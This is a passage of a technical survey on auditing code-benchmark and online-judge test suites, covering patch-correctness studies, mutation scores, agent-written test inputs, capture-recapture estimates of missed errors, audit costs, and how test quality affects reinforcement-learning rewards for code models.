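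Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. They first ran all of each project's existing tests, not just the test files that the benchmark uses. This step alone showed that 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong.

They then built a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences that no existing test covers. It works as follows:

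1. Find functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch. Pick up to ten, preferring those closest to the change.
2. Show a language model both patches, the surrounding code, and an example of how an existing test reaches each function.
3. Ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If some fail with both, ask the model to repair them, up to twice.
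4. Run each remaining test 20 times with each patch. Keep it if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step is meant to remove flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, but it can still let them through. Suppose a test fails 1% of the time with either patch, for reasons unrelated to both. It passes 20 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and fails at least once with probability 18%. The chance that it passes every run with one patch and fails at least once with the other is 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%. Requiring a failure in all 20 runs would remove nearly all such tests, but it would also lose real errors that appear only sometimes.

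PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed every existing test. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, so a current model would probably find more. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found 56 differences, while two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. Pynguin and CoverUp produced tests for only 3 and 40 of those patches, respectively, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of their tests.

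### Why a difference did not settle the matter

Wang, Pradel and Liu picked 77 of the 260 patches and examined them by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a certain setting, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was on, which removed the error but also allowed imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejected and the agent's version accepted.

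Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something else in this way while fixing the reported problem. Six only partly fixed the problem, three made unrelated changes, and two contained plain coding errors.

The four correct patches show two ways a difference can be a false alarm. In two cases, the developers' fix included a change unrelated to the issue. In the other two, PatchDiff had used inputs for which the software's behavior is unspecified. In a contest problem, a validator would reject such inputs, but most Python functions have no validator.

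The 51 undecided patches are the largest group. A typical one was for Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure to a file failed because one of its parts, the canvas, could not be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to an empty value when the figure is loaded. With the developers' fix, the canvas is still available after loading. The only request in the issue was for saving to work, so the agent's patch satisfies it. Whether the patch is good enough depends on whether the canvas must be available after loading, which nobody specified.

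Between 29% and 95% of the sampled differences are errors, depending on how many of the undecided patches are wrong. Examining more patches wouldn't narrow that range much, because the specification lacks the information needed to decide. Wang, Pradel and Liu extrapolated from the certain cases to estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, uses the direct counts instead, because the extrapolation depends on how well the sample represents the rest of the patches.

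The software before either patch could serve as a second reference. In the SymPy case, both the old version and the developers' fix reject imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch changed this behavior even though the issue didn't call for it, which is good evidence of an error. This comparison doesn't help with Matplotlib, because the old version couldn't save the figure at all. In that case, the quickest option is to ask the project's developers whether a reloaded figure should keep its canvas.

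## How much a search finds, what it costs and when to stop

Code coverage is a poor guide for an auditor who has confirmed some errors and must decide whether to keep searching. Programmers often stop writing tests when coverage is high enough, but most wrongly accepted programs already have full coverage.

### Why code coverage is a poor guide

*Who Judges the Judge* measured the test suites on the wrongly accepted programs it had found:

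| Measure | What a perfect score requires | Wrong programs with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | The tests execute every line | 88.2% |
| Branch coverage | The tests take both sides of every decision | 78.9% |
| Mutation score | The tests detect every small change that a tool makes to the program | 32.5% |

To compute the mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change such as < in place of ≤, and counts the copies that fail at least one test. This is the strictest of the three measures, but a wrong program can still have a perfect score.

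In the haiku task, for example, a tool might make seven altered copies of the program that checks whether the sum equals 17, by replacing `==` with `!=`, `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=`, or replacing 17 with 16 or 18. The four original tests detect six of the copies but miss the one with `<=`, because no test has a sum below 17. Adding the test 1 1 1 exposes that copy too. The five tests now have perfect scores on all three measures, but the wrong program still passes all five.

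All three measures depend on the code that the programmer wrote, and the error here is a missing check. The program has no code that examines the individual numbers, so there is no such line for a test to skip or for the tool to alter.

A low score is still useful because it shows which code the tests haven't run. But an auditor who stopped at full line coverage would have generated no inputs for 88.2% of these programs.

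### Counting known wrong programs

A more direct measure is the true-negative rate on a pool of programs known to be wrong, although even a perfect score covers only the errors in that pool.

*AetherCode* collected at least 20 wrong solutions per problem, generated tests automatically, and then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write more tests aimed at those solutions. The final suite rejects all the collected solutions, but this perfect score means less because the experts wrote tests to achieve it.

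Even without this targeting, 20 programs would be weak evidence. If a suite rejects 20 out of 20 randomly chosen wrong programs, then at 95% confidence up to 14% of all wrong programs could still pass it. With 50 programs the limit is about 6%.

An auditor can score the tests more fairly by dividing the pool in two, using one half to improve the tests and the other to measure them. Keeping programs with the same mistake in the same half is better than splitting at random, because copies of a mistake in both halves would make the score too high.

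### Choosing a varied pool

Common errors can dominate a pool of wrong programs. Suppose 90 of 100 programs fail on any large input, and the other 10 each have a different rare error. A suite with one large input scores 90%, even if it misses every rare error.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, reduce this effect by choosing wrong programs that fail in different ways. They write the test results as a matrix, with a row for each wrong program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program fails. These are the rows for the four wrong haiku programs from the first section:

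| Program prints YES if | 5 7 7 | 5 5 7 | 5 6 7 | 7 5 5 | 5 4 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum equals 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sum is at most 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sum is above 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sorted list is [5, 7, 5] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that no row in that set can be built by adding multiples of the others. The top two rows here are identical, so the rank is 3, and the method keeps three programs.

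The rank also limits how many tests the pool needs. The three columns for 5 7 7, 5 5 7 and 5 4 8, for example, are enough to tell apart every pattern of failures in this matrix.

In a real matrix there are many ways to choose independent rows, and the method looks for the set with the least overlap. It measures the overlap of two programs by their Jaccard similarity:

J = tests that both programs fail ÷ tests that at least one of them fails

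The overlap between the programs that check "sum equals 17" and "sum is above 16" is 1/3. Neither shares a failed test with the program that compares against [5, 7, 5], so the other two overlaps are 0 and the average over the three pairs is 1/9.

Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the algorithm starts from a random independent set and swaps one program at a time as long as each swap lowers the average overlap. It then repeats this from other random starts and keeps the best result.

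Luo and colleagues first removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would reject them. They also removed problems on which a single test rejected every wrong program. They kept 9,347 programs for 877 problems, out of about 554,000 wrong submissions. They then tried five methods of generating tests with 13 language models, and the best combination rejected only about 60% of the remaining programs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

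The method can only distinguish errors that the existing tests distinguish. The program that checks for a sum of at most 17 and the one that checks for exactly 17 have identical rows in the matrix, even though only the second is right on the input 1 1 1. More importantly for an audit, a program that passes every official test has a row of zeros, which an independent set can't include, so the pool contains no wrongly accepted programs. A high score on it shows that a search finds many kinds of error, but not that it finds errors the official tests miss.

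### A comparison on new Codeforces problems

Xie and colleagues compared several ways of generating inputs on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the inputs. Its stated training cutoff is January 2026, so it could not have memorized these problems.

Several language models made 1,964 attempts at writing programs, of which 596 compiled and passed the sample tests. Of those 596, 63 counted as wrong because a valid input from at least one of the methods made them fail against the reference solutions.

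For each method, the team calculated the average share of the 63 programs that k of its inputs would expose, if drawn at random from its valid inputs for each problem. If m of a method's N inputs expose a program, the chance that a random k of them include at least one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

With 50 inputs in total and k = 20, a program that only one input exposes has a 40% chance of being caught. If five inputs expose it, the chance is 93%.

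| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.223 | 0.570 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| CodeContests+ | 0.205 | 0.531 | 0.725 | 0.809 |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 0.123 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.711 |
| CodeContests mutation | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.403 | 0.505 |
| Random generator | 0.175 | 0.265 | 0.377 | 0.453 |

With 50 inputs, the agent exposed 60 of the 63 programs and CodeContests+ exposed about 51. The agent had the fewest valid inputs, averaging 43.8 per problem compared with 49 to 54 for the other methods.

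The gap between the agent and CodeContests+ is uncertain because programs for the same problem often fail on the same inputs. In a re-judged version of the pool, 62 wrong programs came from only 19 problems. The team therefore resampled whole problems to calculate 95% confidence intervals. With 50 inputs, the agent led by 14.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.8 to 33.1. With 20 inputs, it led by 12.9 points, but the interval from −1.1 to 35.1 includes zero, so the comparison does not establish that the agent is better.

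The other methods are reconstructions, and some had less information than the originals. CodeContests normally mutates hidden tests as well as samples, but these problems had only samples. EvalPlus normally uses the known type of each value, but its reconstruction had to infer types from the text. Their rows are therefore poor evidence about the published datasets.

The pool includes only wrong programs that at least one method found, so 0.952 is the agent's share of known errors (60 of 63). If another 20 of the 596 programs are wrong, its true share is 60 of 83, or 72%.

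The agent's own findings didn't inflate its score, though. When the team rebuilt the pool without them, it still held all 63 programs, because the four simpler methods together had exposed every one, including the three the agent missed. Those methods needed about 210 inputs per problem, nearly five times as many as the agent, but running extra inputs usually takes little compute.

### One call or an agent

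An agent costs more than a single request to a model. To test whether the extra work helps, Xie and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro both as an agent and as a single call. Both versions received the problem statement, one reference solution, the same list of suggested input types and a budget of 50 inputs. The single call could write a generator, but it received no feedback on whether the generator compiled or its output was valid.

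This table covers the 19 problems and 62 wrong programs in the re-judged pool:

| Method, all with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.801 | 0.903 |
| Four single calls, mixed | 0.688 | 0.790 |
| One call, average of four runs | 0.597 | 0.665 |
| CodeContests+, average of four runs | 0.362 | 0.414 |

With 50 inputs, the agent beat a single call by 23.8 points (interval 7.4 to 41.7). Mixing inputs from four calls, within the same limit of 50, closed about half of that gap. The interval for the remaining difference runs from −10.2 to 33.9 points, so four separate calls may be nearly as good as an agent.

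Between 41% and 55% of the valid inputs from single calls were of maximum size, compared with 18% of the agent's, so a lack of large inputs doesn't explain why single calls did worse.

Xu and colleagues found even less benefit from feedback when attacking individual submissions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, succeeded about as often with ten independent attempts as when it could revise a failed attack up to ten times. An attack needs only one working input, so ten fresh ideas may be as useful as ten revisions of the same idea. A blind suite needs inputs that differ from one another, and feedback may help more with that.

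The four runs of CodeContests+ with 50 inputs scored 0.158, 0.259, 0.562 and 0.677. The method and the model were the same each time, so an auditor who tries a generator only once could easily misjudge it. The Codeforces comparison in the previous table used a single run of CodeContests+ with a stronger model.

### Programs that the official tests rejected

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the searches find the errors that the official tests find. They ran the five agents' AtCoder suites on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, ignoring time-outs as in the audit.

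| Tests | Share of the rejected programs exposed |
|---|---|
| Official tests | 0.936 |
| Five agents, each scored separately | 0.919 to 0.932 |
| Random inputs, up to 50 per problem | 0.827 |

The official tests score below 100% on programs they had rejected, mainly because the team counted only wrong outputs and crashes, not timeouts. The official tests found no wrong output or crash in 1,696 programs. Of these, 1,542 ran out of time on the official inputs but gave a wrong output or crashed on an input from another suite. The other 154 passed the official tests on the team's machine.

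The best agent comes within half a percentage point of the official tests. But random inputs also expose 83% of these programs, so most of them are easy to expose, and miss rates are more informative. Random inputs miss 17.3% of the programs, while the agents miss 6.8% to 8.1%.

The official tests also exposed 1,136 rejected programs missed by the suite from Codex, the agent behind the main AtCoder findings. An auditor with access to the official tests should therefore use both them and the new inputs.

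### Random inputs start faster and flatten sooner

When to stop a search depends partly on the order in which errors turn up. Xie and colleagues tracked this order on 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, a benchmark with Codeforces submissions known to be wrong, using up to 20 inputs per method.

The first random input exposed 65% of the wrong programs that the full random set exposed, while the agent's first input exposed 32% of its eventual total. From the sixth input on, each random input exposed an average of another 0.4% of the known wrong programs, and each agent input another 2.6%. At those rates, ten more inputs would add 4 percentage points for the random generator and 26 for the agent.

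One likely reason is that a large random input triggers many common errors at once, and the next one triggers mostly the same errors. An agent's inputs are often narrower, such as a tree that is a single path or a list of equal values, so each exposes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them are programs that earlier inputs missed.

Random inputs had no such early lead in the Codeforces comparison, where one agent input exposed 22.3% of the wrong programs and one random input exposed 17.5%. These programs had already passed the sample tests, which may have removed many of the easiest errors. The team also measured the two curves differently, drawing the Codeforces inputs in random order but taking the TestCase-Eval inputs in the order the methods produced them.

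On TestCase-Eval, the random generator performs best after one input, but after ten it may find almost nothing new. A flat curve usually means that one generator has run out of new kinds of input, not that few errors remain, and a different generator may still find more.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If 20% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 20% of the fish in the lake. This is called capture-recapture, and auditors can use it with two searches for errors. If one search finds n₁ wrong programs, another finds n₂, and m programs appear in both, the estimated total is

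N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Xie and colleagues don't make such an estimate for AtCoder, but their counts are enough for one. Codex confirmed 589 wrong programs. The other four agents together confirmed 776, which is the combined total of 906 minus the 130 that only Codex found. The two groups share 459 programs, so

N = 589 × 776 / 459 ≈ 996.

The other four agents found 459 of Codex's 589 programs, or 78%. If the 776 wrong programs those four found are also 78% of the total, there are about 996, and the five agents together would have missed only about 90.

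The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 970 to 1,020. That interval is much too narrow, and the estimate itself is almost certainly too low, because the method assumes that the searches are independent. The estimate would be right only if the programs Codex found were no easier for the other agents to find than the programs it missed.

A made-up case shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong programs, 500 easy and 500 hard, and each of two searches finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 500 programs. They share 405 easy ones and 5 hard ones, so the estimate is

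500 × 500 / 410 ≈ 610.

Together, the searches have found 590 different programs. Another 410 remain, 405 of them hard, but the estimate of how many remain is only 20.

The five AtCoder agents worked from the same instructions, problem statement and reference solution, and two of them ran the same model, so they probably overlooked many of the same unusual cases.

Some direct evidence also suggests that the agents missed errors. Before any checks for validity or wrong references, 4,013 accepted programs had failed on an input from the agents, the random generator or the rerun official tests. About 144 of them had failed only on random or official inputs. The team hasn't confirmed those failures, and many may be false alarms, but any real ones would be errors that all five agents missed.

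The figure of 996 is best read as a cautious minimum for the type of error the audit could confirm. It excludes slow programs and problems with several correct outputs. Capture-recapture is more useful when the searches work in very different ways, such as random inputs and an agent that reads the candidate's code, although easy errors will still be easy to find with either.

### What a blind suite costs

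Xie and colleagues report the median output and time that four of their five agents needed to write a test suite for one AtCoder problem. The fifth had no usable record. Models process text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token.

| Agent and model | Output tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 30,500 | 12.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21,700 | 5.8 |
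| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26,300 | 22.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not recorded | 9.1 |

Using more tokens and time didn't lead to more findings. Claude Code used the fewest recorded tokens and the least time, and confirmed 597 wrong programs, the most of the five. OpenCode took about four times as long and confirmed 514.

At the median rate, Codex would need about 3.2 million output tokens and 23 hours for all 106 problems, or much less time if several ran in parallel. At $14 per million output tokens, the price Xu and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, the output would cost about $45, or 8 cents for each of the 589 confirmed programs. The total cost would be higher because providers also charge for the earlier work an agent rereads at every step.

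Running the programs also takes processor time. With 50 inputs for each of 20,375 candidates, the audit needed about a million runs. If a run takes a tenth of a second on average, that is 28 hours on one processor core, or three and a half hours on eight. Programs that hit a two-second limit take 20 times as long per run, so dropping a candidate after it has timed out on several inputs saves time.

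People's time may well cost more than either. At five minutes per finding, the reviewer who checked 203 findings by hand would have spent about 17 hours. False alarms add to the review time.

### What it costs to attack every submission

Codex used 30,500 tokens on its blind suite for a problem, which covered an average of 192 accepted programs, or about 160 tokens per program. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an attack on one submission averaged 5,700 output tokens with GPT-OSS-120B and 13,600 with GPT-5, roughly 36 and 85 times as many.

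The cost of one attempt is calculated from their token counts and listed prices. The success rates below are for submissions that had passed the standard tests before a user found an input on which they failed. The last column assumes that 4.4% of candidates are wrong, as in the AtCoder audit, and that the model has the same success rate on those candidates.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Success on wrong programs | Cost per error found in an audit |
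|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.0006 | 20.2% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.008 | 25.4% | $0.76 |
| GPT-5 | $0.14 | 38.2% | $8.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $0.26 | 44.2% | $13 |

Gemini was about twice as likely to succeed as GPT-OSS-120B, but each attempt cost about 400 times as much. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheap model and use the expensive one only on important programs in which the cheap one finds no error. The expensive model may find errors that the cheap one would miss however many times it was run.

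These success rates are out of date. *Beyond the Verdict* tested newer models on the same kind of submission in October 2026. With one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 67.1% of them and the best model on 77.0%.

Repeated attempts with the cheap model, GPT-OSS-120B, also broke more than 10% of the 5,060 full-score submissions that Xu and colleagues sampled. They sampled more heavily from problems where users had already broken many programs, so the rate for the whole site is probably lower.

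The Universal Online Judge receives about 100,000 submissions a year. Attacking every one with 20,000 attempts would cost an estimated $1 or so per program, or about $100,000 a year, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

The estimate of $1 looks too low for an audit. At the token counts and prices given for GPT-OSS-120B, 20,000 attempts on one program cost about $12.55. The $1 figure would make sense if the attempts stop at the first success, which comes early for many wrong programs. For a correct program, no attempt succeeds, so all 20,000 would run. If all 100,000 submissions were correct, auditing them would cost about $1.26 million a year. The real cost would be lower, since many submissions fail the ordinary tests and don't need an attack.

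Few auditors would make 20,000 attempts on one program. A hundred attempts with GPT-OSS-120B cost about 6 cents, so making 100 attempts on each of the 20,375 AtCoder candidates would cost about $1,280. That is affordable for a single audit but far more than a blind suite costs.

### Keeping fewer tests

A long search leaves the auditor with many tests, and most of them expose the same programs. Liu and colleagues reduced the HumanEval+ suite from an average of 764.1 tests per task to 16.1. They started with a list of things that the smaller suite still had to do:

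- execute every branch of the reference solution that the full suite executes;
- detect every small change to the reference that the full suite detects;
- reject every wrong program by a language model that the full suite rejects.

Choosing the fewest tests that satisfy such a list is a hard problem called set cover. A simple approximation is to pick the test that satisfies the most remaining items, cross those items off, and repeat until none are left.

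On the haiku task, the test 5 4 8 comes first because it rejects three of the four wrong programs on the list. The test 5 5 7 rejects the fourth, so two tests now reject the wrong programs that previously took five.

The smaller suite can miss errors that weren't on the list. Suppose a new program prints YES only if the numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in that order. It passes both remaining tests but fails the full suite on 7 5 5. To make their evaluation fair, Liu and colleagues chose the tests for judging each model without using that model's own programs.

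Running a reduced suite first saves little in an audit, because a program that passes it still has to be run on the rest of the full suite. Suppose 44 of 1,000 candidates are wrong and 16 tests catch them all. The other 956 still need the remaining 748 tests each, so running the 16 first cuts the total number of runs by only about 4%. It saves much more when most programs are wrong, for example when someone has to judge millions of attempts by a model that is learning to write code.

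For the same reason, the auditor should keep the discarded tests. They take up almost no storage space, and one of them may expose an incorrect program written later.

### A rule for stopping

The auditor can stop when another error would cost more to find than it is worth. That means keeping a record of what each part of the search costs and finds:

1. Divide the search into batches, such as one agent's suite for every problem or another 1,000 random inputs per problem.
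2. After each batch, add up the cost of the model, the computing time and the people who checked the disagreements.
3. Count the new confirmed errors. Programs that fail on the same problem for the same reason count once, since a single input can expose dozens of them.
4. Divide the cost by the number of new errors.
5. If the result is above the limit, switch to a method that works differently. Stop when every method worth trying has gone over the limit.

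Returns can fall quickly. In the AtCoder audit, Codex found 589 wrong programs, and the other four agents added only 317 more, an average of 79 each for a similar amount of work. Another agent of the same kind would probably add fewer still, so the next batch should come from a different method, such as attacks on individual programs.

Step 4 doesn't work for a batch that finds nothing. Suppose the auditor has spent C dollars since the last new error, and that new errors turn up at an average rate of r per dollar. The probability of finding none is then e^(−rC), which is about 5% when r = 3/C and lower when r is higher. The next error will therefore probably cost at least C/3 dollars on average. An auditor willing to pay up to $10 per error can stop using a method after spending $30 without finding a new one.

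This calculation assumes a constant rate. In practice the rate tends to fall, because a method usually finds the easiest errors first, so the next error may cost even more than C/3. The calculation also applies only to the method being used. A random generator that has found nothing after $30 of testing may have missed an error that an agent would expose with its first input.

The spending limit depends on how the program will be used. Finding one wrong submission among thousands from an old contest may not be worth a dollar. If the same program will be the reference solution for a benchmark, its error could affect every result on that problem, and spending a hundred dollars to find it would be reasonable.

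## Reporting the error rate and repairing the test suite

When the search stops, the auditor has a list of confirmed wrong programs. Turning it into a rate means choosing what to divide by, and published studies differ on this:

| Rate | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Affected problems | Problems with at least one wrongly accepted program | All problems audited |
| Wrong among accepted | Wrongly accepted programs | All accepted programs |
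| Miss rate (1 − TNR) | Wrongly accepted programs | All wrong programs |

Suppose contestants submit 10,000 programs, the judge accepts 4,000, and an audit proves 120 of those wrong. Then 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the 6,000 rejected programs are all wrong too, the judge accepted 120 of 6,120 wrong programs, or 1.96%.

To convert one rate into the other, let a be the share of all programs that the judge accepts and w the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If every rejected program is wrong,

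miss rate = a·w / (a·w + 1 − a).

The result depends heavily on a, which audits often leave out:

| Share of programs accepted | Wrong among accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.33% |
| 40% | 3% | 1.96% |
| 80% | 3% | 10.7% |

The share of problems found to have at least one wrongly accepted program depends on how many programs the auditor tests per problem. If 1% of accepted programs are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, testing 10 programs per problem flags about 10% of problems and testing 200 flags about 87%, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

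Wrongly accepted programs are concentrated in certain problems. *Who Judges the Judge* covered an average of 577 accepted programs per problem. If the wrong ones had been spread evenly at the study's overall error rate, more than 97% of the problems would have had at least one, but the study found them in only 43.4%.

### Comparing the published rates

In the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, one agent's tests exposed 589 of 20,375 accepted programs as wrong, or 2.9%. The tests from all five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%.

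*Who Judges the Judge* reports 3,440 bugs in 541,552 accepted solutions. A program with two errors could in principle count as two bugs, but the public record for the study's dataset, *TrickyBugs*, describes the contents as "false positive solutions (bugs)", so each bug is evidently one program. That gives a rate of 0.64%, or 0.56% with the group's later count of 3,043. (The 541,552 solutions seem to include those for the 48 problems that the study didn't test, so the rate among tested programs is probably slightly higher.)

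The sevenfold difference between the two studies' AtCoder error rates does not mean the tests were seven times worse in one study, partly because the studies differed in search effort. The earlier study used 100 uniformly random inputs per problem, while each agent wrote up to 50 inputs, many of them aimed at likely mistakes. In the AtCoder audit, the rate rose from 2.9% to 4.4% when four more agents tested exactly the same programs.

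The samples differ as well. Xie and colleagues took at most 200 accepted C++ programs per problem, which gives unpopular problems more weight than they have on the site. Suppose one problem has 200 accepted programs, of which 40 are wrong, and another has 10,000, of which 10 are wrong. Across both problems, 50 of 10,200 programs are wrong, or about 0.5%. A sample of 200 from each would contain about 40 wrong programs in 400, or 10%.

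To estimate the rate for a whole site, an auditor would have to choose problems and programs at random and weight each problem's rate by its number of accepted programs. Xie and colleagues didn't do this, and they say their count is not a site-wide rate.

Their figures also cannot be turned into a miss rate, because the team capped the rejected programs at 300 per problem and the accepted ones at 200. They tested 26,682 rejected programs, and dividing 906 by 906 + 26,682 gives 3.3%, but different caps would give a different percentage for the same judge.

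Each published rate is best read as a minimum for its own sample, because a program counts as correct if the search finds no error in it. The minimum holds only if the findings are right. In the AtCoder audit, the rate would still be 4.4% after removing the about 17 findings that might be false.

A report can account for all this in one sentence, such as "Of 20,375 accepted C++ programs for 106 AtCoder problems, with at most 200 per problem, five agents writing up to 50 inputs each exposed at least 906 (4.4%) as wrong, not counting time-outs."

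### Repairing the suite

The counterexamples can also improve the test suite and any dataset that relies on its verdicts:

1. Add each confirmed counterexample to the suite with its correct output.
2. Run every accepted program on the new tests, including programs that the audit didn't sample.
3. Investigate each accepted program that now fails. If the program is wrong, change its label. If the test is wrong, correct or remove the test.
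4. If a relabeled program served as a reference, replace it and recompute the expected outputs that depended on it.
5. Recalculate the suite's true-positive and true-negative rates with the new labels.

Skipping the relabeling makes a good repair look like damage. In the example with 10,000 programs, suppose the new tests expose all 120 wrongly accepted programs and reject no correct ones:

| Suite | TPR, old labels | TNR, old labels | TPR, new labels | TNR, new labels |
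|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.04% |
| After repair | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new labels show that the suite has improved, but it seems worse under the old labels because it now rejects 120 of 4,000 programs previously labeled correct.

A falling TPR doesn't prove that a repair is good, because a new test with a wrong expected output also makes accepted programs fail. The rate is the same whether 120 wrong programs fail or 120 correct ones.

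When Shi and colleagues added their CodeHacker counterexamples to CodeContests+, the TPR fell from 96.02% to 95.86% on problems with one correct output, and from 96.62% to 96.38% on problems that need a checker. They interpret the drop as a correction of old mistakes, and they mark a lower TPR as better in their main results table. By that standard, TACO's suite would be the best for problems that need a checker, because it accepts only 82.67% of the programs labeled correct.

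Their interpretation may still be right, since they reviewed every validator and checker they had modified. Experts also examined 600 of the new tests and found that all were valid and made their target programs fail. But the official tests had already rejected those programs. Showing that the drop was a correction would require examining the accepted programs that newly failed, as in step 3.

Repairing a benchmark's tests changes the scores of the models it ranks, as it did for HumanEval. Shi and colleagues judged several models again on their repaired problems:

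| Model | Score before | Score after | Passing programs that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without extended reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

The weaker models lost a larger share of their passing programs. Gemini and GPT-5-Mini also swapped places, but the gap was only 0.2 percentage points in each direction. That is too small to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5-Mini is more robust.

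### When the official verdict counts as the truth

Step 3 leaves open whether the program or the test is at fault. Some methods of building test suites settle this in advance by trusting the program. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. A language model writes a generator and a set of commands for it, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs.
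2. The system runs the tests on solutions that the contest site accepted and on solutions that it rejected.
3. It reports back every accepted solution that failed and every rejected solution that passed.
4. The model looks for the cause, edits the generator and replaces or adds commands.
5. The loop ends when the TPR and TNR both reach their targets, or after a set number of rounds.

The third step causes trouble for an audit. On the haiku task, the site has accepted the program that checks whether the numbers sum to 17, so the loop treats it as correct. If the generator produces 5 4 8, the program fails, and the loop reports that the tests have rejected a correct solution. The model may then stop generating such inputs. The measured TPR then rises because the suite no longer includes the one test that exposed the error.

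Xie and colleagues make this objection, which is sound for an audit. It is not known how often the loop discards good tests. One wrongly accepted program among 300 lowers the TPR by only a third of a percentage point, which may not push it below the target. The danger is greater on problems where many accepted programs are wrong. On the worst problem in the AtCoder audit, at least 44% of the sampled programs were wrong, so a perfect suite would have a measured TPR of at most 56%, and the loop would keep changing it.

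Someone building training data who can't investigate each failure will usually do better by trusting the site's verdict and assuming the test is wrong. Of the 4,013 accepted AtCoder programs that failed some test before any checks, the audit confirmed fewer than a quarter as wrong. This rule would have improved the original CodeContests tests, about a third of which were invalid.

The finished dataset has 11,682 problems, with an average of 40 tests each. Cai and colleagues report an average TPR of 89.37% and an average TNR of 90.89% over about 11 million solutions. These rates measure agreement with the contest sites, so they can't show how many wrongly accepted programs the tests expose. The 11 million solutions include those that supplied the feedback, which probably makes both rates somewhat too high.

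An audit could use the loop with one change. When an accepted solution fails a test, the system would set the test aside and check the failure by brute force or with other references. It would change the test only if the solution turned out to be right.

### Why small error rates matter in training

Developers often train code-writing models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs and gets a reward for each one that passes the tests, which makes it more likely to write similar programs. It gets the same reward for a wrong program that passes as for a correct one.

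The share of rewards that go to wrong programs depends on how often the model is right. The next table uses the rates that Shi and colleagues measured on problems with one correct output, and assumes that they also hold for the model's programs:

| Suite | TPR | TNR | Wrong among passing, if half the programs are correct | Wrong among passing, if a tenth are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 85.7% | 13% | 57% |
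| With CodeHacker's tests | 95.9% | 96.3% | 4% | 26% |

On problems that the model rarely solves, a suite that rejects 86% of wrong programs would give most of its rewards to wrong ones.

Measurements by He and colleagues show the same pattern. On the hardest group of problems, 44% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the HardTests suite were wrong, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, a stronger model. With TACO's tests, the shares were 82% and 37%. On the easiest problems, the shares with HardTests were only 5% and 1%.

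### What better tests changed in training

Three teams trained the same model with weaker and stronger tests and compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Each score is the share of problems the model solved in one attempt.

| Study | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests | Score with weaker | Score with stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests | Part of CodeContests+ | 62.2% | 63.7% |
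| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | TACO | HardTests | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | CodeContests+ | CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 43.9% | 46.7% |

The stronger tests gave better scores in every comparison, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Each team had built the stronger suite itself, and none reports a margin of error for the scores.

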